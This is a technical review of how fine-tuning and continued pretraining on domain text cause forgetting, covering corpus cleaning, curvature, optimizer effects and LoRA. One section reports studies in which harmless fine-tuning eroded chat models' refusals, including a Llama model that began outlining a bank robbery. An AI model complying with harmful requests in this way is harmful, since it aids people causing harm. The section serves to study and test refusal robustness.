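| Accuracy with retrieval | 0.767 | 0.706 | 0.785 | 0.748 |
| Pairs with new knowledge | 35.6% | 36.1% | 36.9% | 36.5% |

Both groups of raters preferred the fully cleaned corpus, but it did not help the models more than the original did. Rewriting the transcript lowered accuracy by 0.061 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.090). Filtering raised it by 0.018, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rewriting and filtering together lowered accuracy by 0.020, within the range of 0.045 that Shin and Kim had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. All these differences are small compared with the benefit of having any of the corpora, since the models scored 0.231 with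 no text and 0.748 with the fully cleaned corpus.

The size of the penalty for rewriting depends on which questions are counted. Most reference answers came from the corrected transcripts and shared wording with the cleaned corpora, which could have raised those corpora's scores unfairly, so the researchers excluded 48 of the 163 questions. With all the questions included, the penalty was only 0.007. The exclusion was reasonable, but the safer conclusion is that rewriting did not help. It is also unclear why rewriting would do harm, because only 1.3% of the questions it produced also appeared in the original corpus.

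The researchers also fine-tuned two models on each corpus with LoRA, using rank 16 and three epochs. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 1.6 points on average, and only 9 of 96 combinations of model and task improved. Cleaning the corpus made no significant difference. The prompt format mattered more than cleaning. The apparent loss nearly doubled, to 3.1 points, when every model had to use the same format.

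These models got worse even though they were trained on questions and answers, so the question-and-answer format alone does not prevent the decline. However, the benchmarks did not cover the conference sessions, so the models may have learned facts that were not tested.

Shin and Kim argue against forgetting as the cause, because performance on general knowledge fell less than performance in the two fields. They also argue against overfitting, because larger training sets did not cause more damage. That second argument is weak, since overfitting usually gets worse with smaller training sets, and their four corpora were nearly the same size.

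### Correcting a text and polishing it

The filter in the Korean study left about two-thirds of the pairs unchanged. Of the pairs it reworded, fewer than one in a hundred had a different number or term afterwards. The new wording may be clearer to a person, but it gives a model the same facts.

Rewriting the transcript was meant to correct real errors, but there were few. The recordings were clear, and the language model that wrote the pairs had already left out most of the filler and misheard words. Even without cleaning, about 99.6% of pairs contained real content from the field rather than transcription noise. The study therefore does not show what correction would do for bad recordings or poor scans, where many more facts are wrong.

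Automatic quality scores can fail to separate the two kinds of cleaning. Many filters use a classifier that compares each document with a trusted collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these classifiers measure something close to similarity in style or subject. A filter that uses textbooks as its trusted collection could discard a terse but accurate technical standard and keep a fluent page that gives the wrong torque value.

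A team can check its own cleaning by choosing a hundred values, such as torques and part numbers, from the original pages and looking them up in the corpus before and after each stage. If more of them are correct and still next to the right product name, the stage has removed errors. If the count stays the same while the ratings rise, the stage has improved only the wording. Shin and Kim still recommend improving the wording of a corpus that people will read, but they found no reason to do so when the aim is to add knowledge to a model.

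## Why does a model lose abilities that the new text has nothing to do with?

Training on even a clean pump manual can weaken a model's ability to do algebra, write French or refuse dangerous requests, although the manual contains no examples of these. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. In the experiment by Padmanabhan and colleagues, one epoch of training on news-style passages halved Qwen-2.5-7B's mathematics score.

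Two possible updates might improve the model's prediction of the new text equally, even though one of them ruins its algebra. The loss is the same for both, so training does not favor the harmless one. During the original pretraining, an update that damaged algebra raised the loss the next time algebra came up, and later updates repaired the damage. Fine-tuning on a corpus of manuals does not repair it, because the manuals contain no algebra.

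### Steep and flat directions

How much an update costs in old ability depends on how sharply the old loss curves around the current weights. For a small change Δθ in the weights θ, the rise in the old loss is approximately:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta\theta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes its curvature. This kind of approximation normally starts with the gradient times the change. *PLATE* (2026) and *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) both explain that this term is nearly zero here because the earlier training has already brought the gradient of the old loss close to zero. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives the same formula with the Fisher information matrix, a common substitute for H.

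In a model with only two weights that don't interact, the old loss might have a curvature of 1 for the first weight (the flat direction) and 100 for the second (the steep direction). If training moves the first weight by a and the second by b, the old loss rises by ½(a² + 100b²).

| Change in the flat weight | Change in the steep weight | Rise in the old loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
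| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |

Suppose that moving either weight by 0.1 lowers the loss on the manuals by the same amount. Moving both by 0.1 then lowers that loss as much as moving only the flat weight by 0.2, but the model loses 25 times as much of its old ability. Ordinary training moves both because the loss on the manuals has the same slope for each.

A real model has billions of weights, so H is too large to write out in full. Some methods, including the one in *Sculpting Subspaces*, estimate the steep directions and keep the updates away from them.

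The formula holds only for small changes. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), which used it to explain why some training settings cause less forgetting, acknowledges that the formula can be "arbitrarily bad" for larger ones. Curvature alone also doesn't determine forgetting. In *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), forgetting varied considerably with the choice of the second task, even though the first stayed the same. That is consistent with the formula, since the second task determines Δθ, but it means that a team can't judge the risk from the model alone.

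### Tokens that the new text rarely contains

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting to the last step of the network, where the model turns its internal state into probabilities.

At each position the network computes a hidden state h. Every token t in the vocabulary has its own output vector w_t, and the model scores the token by multiplying the two. A function called softmax then converts all the scores into probabilities p_t. If y is the token that really comes next, the gradient for each output vector is:

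$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\left(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h$$

The term in bold is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Suppose the text so far is "Tighten the cover", the correct next token is "bolts", and the model gives "bolts" a probability of 0.6 and "sonnet" a probability of 0.000001. The bracket is −0.4 for "bolts", so training moves its vector towards h. For "sonnet" it is +0.000001, so training moves that vector very slightly away from h. Elsewhere in the manuals, "bolts" is sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect, so training moves its vector both ways. "Sonnet" is never correct, so training moves its vector away from h at every position.

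Pushes this small would hardly matter if the step were proportional to the gradient. But most language models train with an optimizer called Adam, which rescales each step:

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a constant, by default 10⁻⁸. If the gradient for a weight stays at 10⁻⁶, the fraction is about 0.99 and the weight moves by almost the full learning rate. A weight with a much larger gradient that keeps changing sign moves less, because the positive and negative values mostly cancel in m̂. Adam therefore turns the small but steady push on "sonnet" into nearly full-sized steps. When later asked about Shakespeare, the model may give the word too low a probability.

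The vectors that represent tokens in the model's input avoid this problem. They receive a gradient only when their token appears in the text.

Han and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the risk before training. They count the positions in a sample of old text where the correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M, a small open model, with forgetting measured as the rise in loss on old text.

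| New corpus | Old text with a rare or missing token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 |

A rise of 0.043 increases perplexity by about 4%, and a rise of 0.657 nearly doubles it. The three corpora ranked in the same order in two other models. But the count predicts only the order. From code to Korean, the count rises by 7 points, while the forgetting grows eightfold. Korean also differs from English web text in many ways besides vocabulary.

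The freezing tests are better evidence. While training on Korean, Han and colleagues held the output weights with the smallest gradients at their original values. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, and the models learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed only 0.4% to 12.3%. Even so, about half or more of the forgetting, depending on the model, must have come from changes to weights other than the frozen output weights.

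The researchers' remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output vectors only. A weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ then moves by 1% of the learning rate, while one with a gradient of 10⁻³ still moves by 91%. On Korean text, this removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters. It generally didn't reduce how much the models learned, but in two of six runs with Pythia-410M it prevented little forgetting and also reduced learning. The change has to be in place during training, because editing the drifted vectors afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost.

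The same change to ε may help much less with English manuals. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and responses, the change removed only 5.6% to 14.6% of the forgetting, compared with 29.8% to 43.3% for KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction set. Much of the forgetting from the English data arose in the layers in the body of the network, which also learn the new material, so freezing them reduced learning too.

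English manuals share most of their everyday words with web text, but many of those words may still be rare in a small collection. A team can run the count on its own corpus, but would probably need a threshold other than 1,000, since the Korean runs used 40 million tokens. The main results also measure how well a model predicts old text, not how well it answers questions.

### Why heavily trained models may be more fragile

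Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as Llama-2-7B. The extra training makes the original model better, but it may also make it easier to damage through fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After they instruction-tuned both, the 3-trillion-token version was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, about the same as a version trained on half as much text.

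To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In the formula above, the same Δθ raised the old loss more because that loss had become steeper. Eventually this increase outweighed the benefit of longer pretraining. The researchers did not find this reversal in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, so a team with an 8-billion-parameter model can't assume that it has this problem.

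*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the main cause may be the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining, rather than the number of tokens. If a single weight is at a distance x from the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature c, the gradient is cx, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight to (1 − ηc)x. If ηc is greater than 2, the weight lands on the other side of the valley, farther from the bottom than it started. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of steep valleys that they could settle into at a lower rate.

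Researchers could check this in SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The estimated steepness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate came down. In SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to cause more forgetting at that point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. Lowering the learning rate can't easily explain everything, because Springer and colleagues brought it down to zero in all of their small models and still found that longer training made the models more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

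A low learning rate during further training also helps a model keep its general abilities. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at several rates and compared them at the same training loss. Those trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tasks, despite fitting the new data equally well. The researchers found that doubling the size of a training step roughly doubles the shift in the model's internal states but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. If the loss improves only 1.5 times as much, for example, the model shifts a third more for the same improvement.

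*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) recommends the smallest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task, but notes that low rates need many more training steps.

The Chinese company Baichuan gave up on continued pretraining because of forgetting. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes the medical model it trained from scratch instead, on 20 trillion tokens. In preliminary experiments, the developers had continued training from well-trained models and found it difficult to improve medical ability without losing general ability, especially if the learning rate had already come down. They give no figures for this, and the company has some interest in justifying the higher cost of training from scratch.

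Other teams have had only mild losses. In *Continuous Training and Fine-tuning for Domain-Specific Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, Guo and Hua (2023) trained Llama-2-13B for one epoch on about a billion tokens of Chinese medical questions and answers, without mixing in general text, and then fine-tuned it on exam questions. The resulting model scored 43.8% on a Chinese medical exam, compared with 39.3% for a model that had only the exam training. Its MMLU score was lower, at 57.0 compared with 58.6, and its score on a similar test of general knowledge in Chinese was 0.9 points lower. Llama 2 had far less pretraining than current models, which may have helped. But the Qwen models that Doll and colleagues trained on German medical text had also finished pretraining, and most improved on medical exams.

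### Prediction, reasoning and refusals

Continued pretraining can damage general language ability more than instruction tuning does. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared how well 14 models and the models they came from predict ordinary web text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the loss rose by 0.050 in the instruction-tuned version, 0.135 in the version further pretrained on code and 0.485 in the one further pretrained on mathematics. That last increase corresponds to about 60% higher perplexity. In the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, perplexity more than doubled.

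Instruction following and reasoning can suffer even in a short run, as both did in Qwen-2.5-7B after its one epoch of news passages.

Chat models can also stop refusing harmful requests, which few teams would think to test for after training on pump manuals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, mostly with LoRA and with only 1,600 examples per run. They then tested the 138 resulting models on 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers.

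In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, which contains nothing about robbing banks, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Two other instruction sets weakened them in 18 and 15 of 21 runs. Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. A plausible reason is that general instruction sets train a model to comply with all kinds of requests, while exam questions train it on one narrow task.

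However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on MedQA, the same collection of medical exam questions, substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues found no such effect with the same model and data, so the difference must come from the training settings or the harmful requests used in the test.

All of these datasets consist of requests and responses, so the experiments don't measure how training on raw manuals affects refusals. But manuals contain no refusals either, so the training loss doesn't penalize the model for ceasing to refuse. A team that trains a chat model on its own documents should include harmful requests in the tests it runs before and after training.

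### Lost access or lost knowledge

Researchers have looked inside models to find out whether training erased their ability to refuse requests or only stopped them from using it.

Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the hidden states of each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well in all 138 fine-tuned models as in the originals, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

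The change appeared a few tokens later, where the model computes the first word of its answer. There the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to 38% of its original size in the typical model with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. A classifier can detect information in a model without proving that the model uses it. But the result fits the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which ten examples of refusing restored almost all of a chat model's refusals.

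A model that has only lost access to an ability can lose the ability itself if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then continued on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the hundredth update, but until about that update its hidden states still distinguished a French sentence from the same tokens in random order. It recovered French immediately if the researchers brought French text back before that point, but relearned it much less well if they did so later.

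They explain the delay by two kinds of movement in the weights. The new text pushes some weights steadily in one direction, so after t updates at learning rate η they have moved a distance proportional to ηt. This quickly changes what the model writes. Random differences between batches also move the weights, but these movements partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as η√t. The random movements slowly degrade what the model had already learned.

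The number of updates needed to travel a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the steady push and to 1/η² for the random drift. With a third of the learning rate, the change in behaviour takes three times as many updates but the deeper loss takes nine times as many, which is another reason to use a low rate. Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships at three learning rates in models trained on an artificial grammar.

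The limit depends on the model and its settings, so it won't always fall at the hundredth update. The experiments also only narrowed what a model should write and taught it nothing new. When the researchers fine-tuned two larger models to write code, they found a similar delay only in some cases.

Some new facts keep old ones hidden for longer than others do. Palit and colleagues repeated their invented-people experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, and tracked real facts that it could already recall. Recall of these old facts again fell and then recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it kept falling when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products.

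The researchers attribute this to clues in the product names. If a product is clearly a car, a shift towards the names of carmakers helps the model guess the manufacturer. Training therefore does not push the model to undo the shift, even though it hides the old facts. Pump manuals may have the same effect, because a pump's type gives a clue to its torque values.

Most of those old facts were still in the model. Palit and colleagues largely restored them by removing the single strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair also made the model lose some of its new facts, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. They tested it on only one pretrained model.

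Forgetting isn't always this easy to reverse. After training, Han and colleagues also removed a shared direction from the output vectors of missing tokens, but this hardly reduced the loss on old text. That doesn't contradict the result from Palit and colleagues, who edited the layers before the output and tested recall of facts. Together, the two results suggest that no single repair works for everything a model has lost.

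Yang tested an even simpler repair, which raises or lowers the score of each common token by a fixed amount and adjusts the model's overall confidence. If training had only made certain words too unlikely, this should have helped. It recovered up to 36% of the extra loss in instruction-tuned models, but only about 1% in the mathematics models and almost nothing in the code models. The mathematics and code models had trained on far more text than any collection of manuals contains, so they may have been well past the stage at which forgetting is easy to reverse. The knowledge could also still be in the models, but in a form that a fixed correction can't recover.

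A team can also use the brief retraining described earlier for facts to test whether a general ability has been erased. If a copy regains its mathematical ability after a short run on general requests that contain no mathematics, training on the manuals can't have erased that ability.

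## Does LoRA limit the damage?

LoRA reduces forgetting in most comparisons, but much of the benefit comes from changing the model less, which a lower learning rate can also do. The manufacturing model and the first AstroLLaMA both did badly even though their developers trained them with low-rank adapters. Many teams use LoRA because they lack the memory for full fine-tuning, and some also expect it to protect the model because it never alters the original weights.

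### A correction made of two thin matrices

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced each chosen weight matrix W₀ with:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant the team chooses. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter.

A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is then zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original until the first update. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor.

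An attention matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

This saves memory because Adam stores two running averages for every number it trains. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, a team can add the correction to W₀ once, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

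QLoRA saves more memory by storing W₀ in 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. This shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The software expands the weights for each calculation and keeps A and B at a higher precision. Rounding to 4 bits changes the model slightly before any training, so a fair test compares the trained model with the compressed original.

Hu and colleagues divided α by r so that they would not have to retune other settings when they changed the rank. But if r increases and α stays the same, the division also weakens the correction. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that this weakening may have misled them, since they saw no benefit from rank 64 and concluded that ranks such as 4 or 8 were enough.

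### Why a small update can do harm

LoRA trains only 0.8% as many numbers as the layer contains, but their product BA changes nearly all of the layer's 16.8 million weights. For an input x, the layer's output shifts by (α/r)B(Ax). A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B turns those 16 into a change in the output. For an input from an algebra problem, the layer's output stays about the same only if all 16 numbers are close to zero, and training on manuals does nothing to ensure that.

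LoRA limits how many directions each matrix can move in, but it does not ensure that those directions are flat or limit how far the matrix moves along them. Cao and colleagues, for instance, weakened refusals in many chat models mostly with LoRA.

Some of LoRA's protection may come from the layers it leaves unchanged. Teams using LoRA usually freeze the vectors in the output layer, and Han and colleagues traced a large share of the forgetting to those vectors.

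### Code and mathematics on billions of tokens

In the best-known comparison on raw text, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

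The table gives the best skill scores. The general scores come from the end of training or close to it.

| Training text | Method | Skill score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Full fine-tuning | 0.263 | 0.545 |
| Python code | LoRA, rank 256 | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Mathematical web pages | Full fine-tuning | 0.293 | 0.613 |
| Mathematical web pages | LoRA, rank 256 | 0.203 | 0.616 |

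When trained on code, a model using LoRA kept 7 points more general ability than one that was fully fine-tuned, but it learned less about code. LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. The two methods' HumanEval scores differed by only 0.039, or about six problems, but the gap widened as training went on.

On mathematics, the model learned much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning and forgot almost as much. The mathematical pages are largely English sentences, so they caused little forgetting to begin with, the least of any dataset in the study. English manuals are probably closer to these pages than to code, so a team training on manuals shouldn't count on the 7 points.

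Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning changed each weight matrix. Even after 250 million tokens of code, capturing 90% of the variation in that change would have required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people normally use with LoRA. This may explain why LoRA fell behind. They recommend using LoRA for instruction tuning and avoiding it for continued pretraining.

LoRA did better on supervised data. A model trained on questions and answers about code with LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval (0.498 against 0.497) and forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard defences against overfitting, did not reduce forgetting in the same test.

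### How much an adapter can hold

LoRA's slow learning on large corpora may not matter for a collection of manuals, which is thousands of times smaller than 20 billion tokens. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 report by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512, and tried a range of learning rates for every setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the adapter covered all the layers and was large enough for the data.

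Comparing an adapter's capacity with the amount of new information in the training text gives a rough idea of whether the adapter is large enough. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains at most about 1 bit of new information per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens could contain more than ten times that, which fits the results of Biderman and colleagues.

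For the company with 5 million tokens of manuals, the same arithmetic gives at most 5 million bits, or 20 million if the manuals are four times harder to predict. A rank-16 adapter on all layers has about 44 million parameters and could hold about 88 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. That rate comes from long training on artificial data, so a short run would store less, but capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. The adapter is also large enough to memorise the manuals word for word, so LoRA doesn't protect against overfitting on a small corpus.

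Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary tests suggest a ratio of about 15 for runs of under 100 updates. A team that copies its learning rate from a full fine-tuning recipe will therefore set it too low for LoRA. The model will learn and forget little, and the team may attribute the limited forgetting to LoRA instead of the low learning rate.

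LoRA's results also depend on which layers it adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. Most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter with 0.24 billion parameters in the feed-forward layers learned more than one with 0.25 billion in the attention layers. Biderman and colleagues also got worse results from adapting only the attention layers. Sagor and colleagues adapted only those layers in their manufacturing model.

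Thinking Machines measured how well the models learned but did not test what they forgot. Its report shows that LoRA can be a good substitute for full fine-tuning, but doesn't show whether LoRA does less damage.

### Full fine-tuning at a lower rate

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, measured learning and forgetting over a range of learning rates. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small on mathematics, general instructions and code, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics. They also saved checkpoints during training, so each method produced many models with different balances of old and new ability.

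For every LoRA checkpoint in the GPT-2 runs, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also did better with Llama-2-7B. Among the GPT-2 LoRA runs, higher ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting.

This advantage depended on the optimizer. Full fine-tuning gave the best balance between learning and forgetting when it used the same optimizer as the original pretraining, which for Llama 2 was AdamW. When Liu and colleagues switched to another optimizer, the model forgot more for the same amount of learning.

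Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Biderman and colleagues because the two teams chose their learning rates differently. Biderman and colleagues used the rate that produced the most learning for each method. At that rate, full fine-tuning changes the model a great deal and causes more forgetting than LoRA. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only the results at each method's best-learning rate. At lower rates, full fine-tuning led to less learning and less forgetting, as LoRA does. Rofin and colleagues' results on learning rates are consistent with this.

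So if a team wants as much learning as possible, LoRA will usually preserve the model's general ability better than full fine-tuning. If the team can accept somewhat less learning and has enough memory, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate may do as well or better.

It is uncertain how far this applies to manuals, because Liu and colleagues trained only on supervised data. Their only test at 7 billion parameters used the same mathematics questions on which Biderman and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning gave a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. On questions about code, Biderman and colleagues found that rank-256 LoRA matched the skill of full fine-tuning with less forgetting, but Liu and colleagues tested code only on the much smaller GPT-2. When Biderman and colleagues trained on raw code, the fully fine-tuned model forgot more than the LoRA model at any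 given HumanEval score. A lower learning rate might remove that difference too, but neither study tested this.

### New directions in the weights

LoRA can also leave a model more forgetful than full fine-tuning would. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the reason in the weights themselves, using a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

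$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how strongly the input points in the direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the strength σᵢ, and adds that much of the direction uᵢ to the output. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten strongest parts of each matrix after training and looked for similar directions in the original matrix.

After full fine-tuning, nearly all the strong parts of the matrix closely matched parts of the original, but after LoRA, some pointed in directions unlike any in the original. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. They found them in Llama-2-7B models from Biderman and colleagues at ranks up to 256, but not in a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048.

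One way to test whether the new directions cause forgetting is to weaken the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the new directions cause much of the forgetting and that keeping them at full strength adds little to test accuracy.

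The number of these directions depended on the settings. In RoBERTa, higher learning rates produced more of them and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The correlation between the number of directions and forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B.

Models trained with α fixed at 8 did as well on the new task as models with α set to 2r, but forgot much more. Thinking Machines used α = 32 for every rank and could not improve on it, but the company measured only learning, so it could have missed a difference in forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that α = 2r also helped learning at high ranks.

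Repeated training made the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, adding each adapter to the weights before starting the next. As new directions accumulated, the LoRA models lost the earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, especially at low ranks. A company that updates its model with each new batch of manuals would be doing something similar. The results suggest it would do better to keep the adapters separate and load the one it needs.

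*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite result for a similar model, BERT. Over four tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, which was probably far too low for LoRA. Despite forgetting almost nothing, the LoRA models ended with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Training only the final classifier also caused little forgetting, so the LoRA models most likely forgot little because they had changed very little.

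### Variants that aim at less forgetting

Some newer versions of LoRA add a penalty to the training loss. The method of Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, discourages movement in the steep directions of the old loss. Before training, it estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on general text are to each number in the adapter. The simplest version of the new loss is:

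$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{i,0})^2$$

Here θᵢ is a number in the adapter, θᵢ,₀ is its starting value and Fᵢ is the sum of its squared gradients on the general text. A larger λ protects more of the old ability but reduces learning somewhat. In tests with a Llama model learning mathematics, the researchers report a better balance between learning and retention than with methods that ignore curvature. A small sample of text in place of the original pretraining data was enough, which is useful because developers rarely publish that data.

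Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, start from a different observation. Adapters often put most of their change into a few directions and leave the rest of their rank nearly unused. They measure how evenly an adapter spreads its change with:

$$\text{effective rank}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

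The σᵢ are now the strengths of the parts of the correction BA. A rank-16 adapter with 16 equal strengths has an effective rank of 16, but if one strength is 10 and the other fifteen are 1, the effective rank is only 1.3. The penalty pushes training toward a higher effective rank.

Sawada and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at rank 896 on a mixture of mathematics questions, translations and instructions in Hausa. Ordinary LoRA ended with a perplexity of 19.6 on Wikipedia text. Adding a moderate penalty lowered this to 14.65 and also improved the fit to the training mixture. Fully fine-tuning the same layers gave 16.56 in a single run, so ordinary LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning by this measure. A weaker penalty lowered Wikipedia perplexity at every rank of 16 or more in three models.

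The share of the update that lay in new directions was 96% without the penalty and 97% with it, so new directions are evidently not harmful in themselves. The damage may come from concentrating the change in a few strong new directions, which would fit Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that weakening the strongest one helps. Both variants were developed on supervised data, so a team training on raw manuals would need to test them itself.

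### Could training alone have ruined the manufacturing model?

Sagor and colleagues report a learning rate of one millionth, but not the rank, α or the number of updates. If their corpus held 5 million tokens in sequences of 2,048, nine epochs at their batch size of 8 would take about 2,750 updates. Each Adam update changes an entry in the adapter by at most roughly the learning rate, so no entry could have moved by more than about 0.003 in total. At 0.0002, a common learning rate for LoRA, the limit would be 0.55.

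Both figures are upper limits, because an entry moves back and forth when its gradient changes sign. In Hugging Face's adapter library, the entries of A start between about −0.016 and 0.016 for a matrix with 4,096 columns. A movement of 0.003 would change A only a little, and the entries of B, which start at zero, would stay within 0.003 of zero. Many teams get usable models from runs in which the adapter's entries can move 200 times as far.

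Training alone therefore seems unlikely to have made two-thirds of the answers hard to understand, but this inference rests on assumed settings. A very large α or a larger starting scale would multiply the effect. Biderman and colleagues describe implementations in which the entries of A have a standard deviation of 1, about a hundred times larger. The published learning rate could also be a misprint.

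A similar project had a much better outcome. In *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the raw text of 1,704 journal articles, about 29 million tokens. They also adapted only the attention layers, at rank 16 with α = 32, and trained for three epochs. Accuracy on 127 multiple-choice questions about additive manufacturing rose from about 88% to about 93%.

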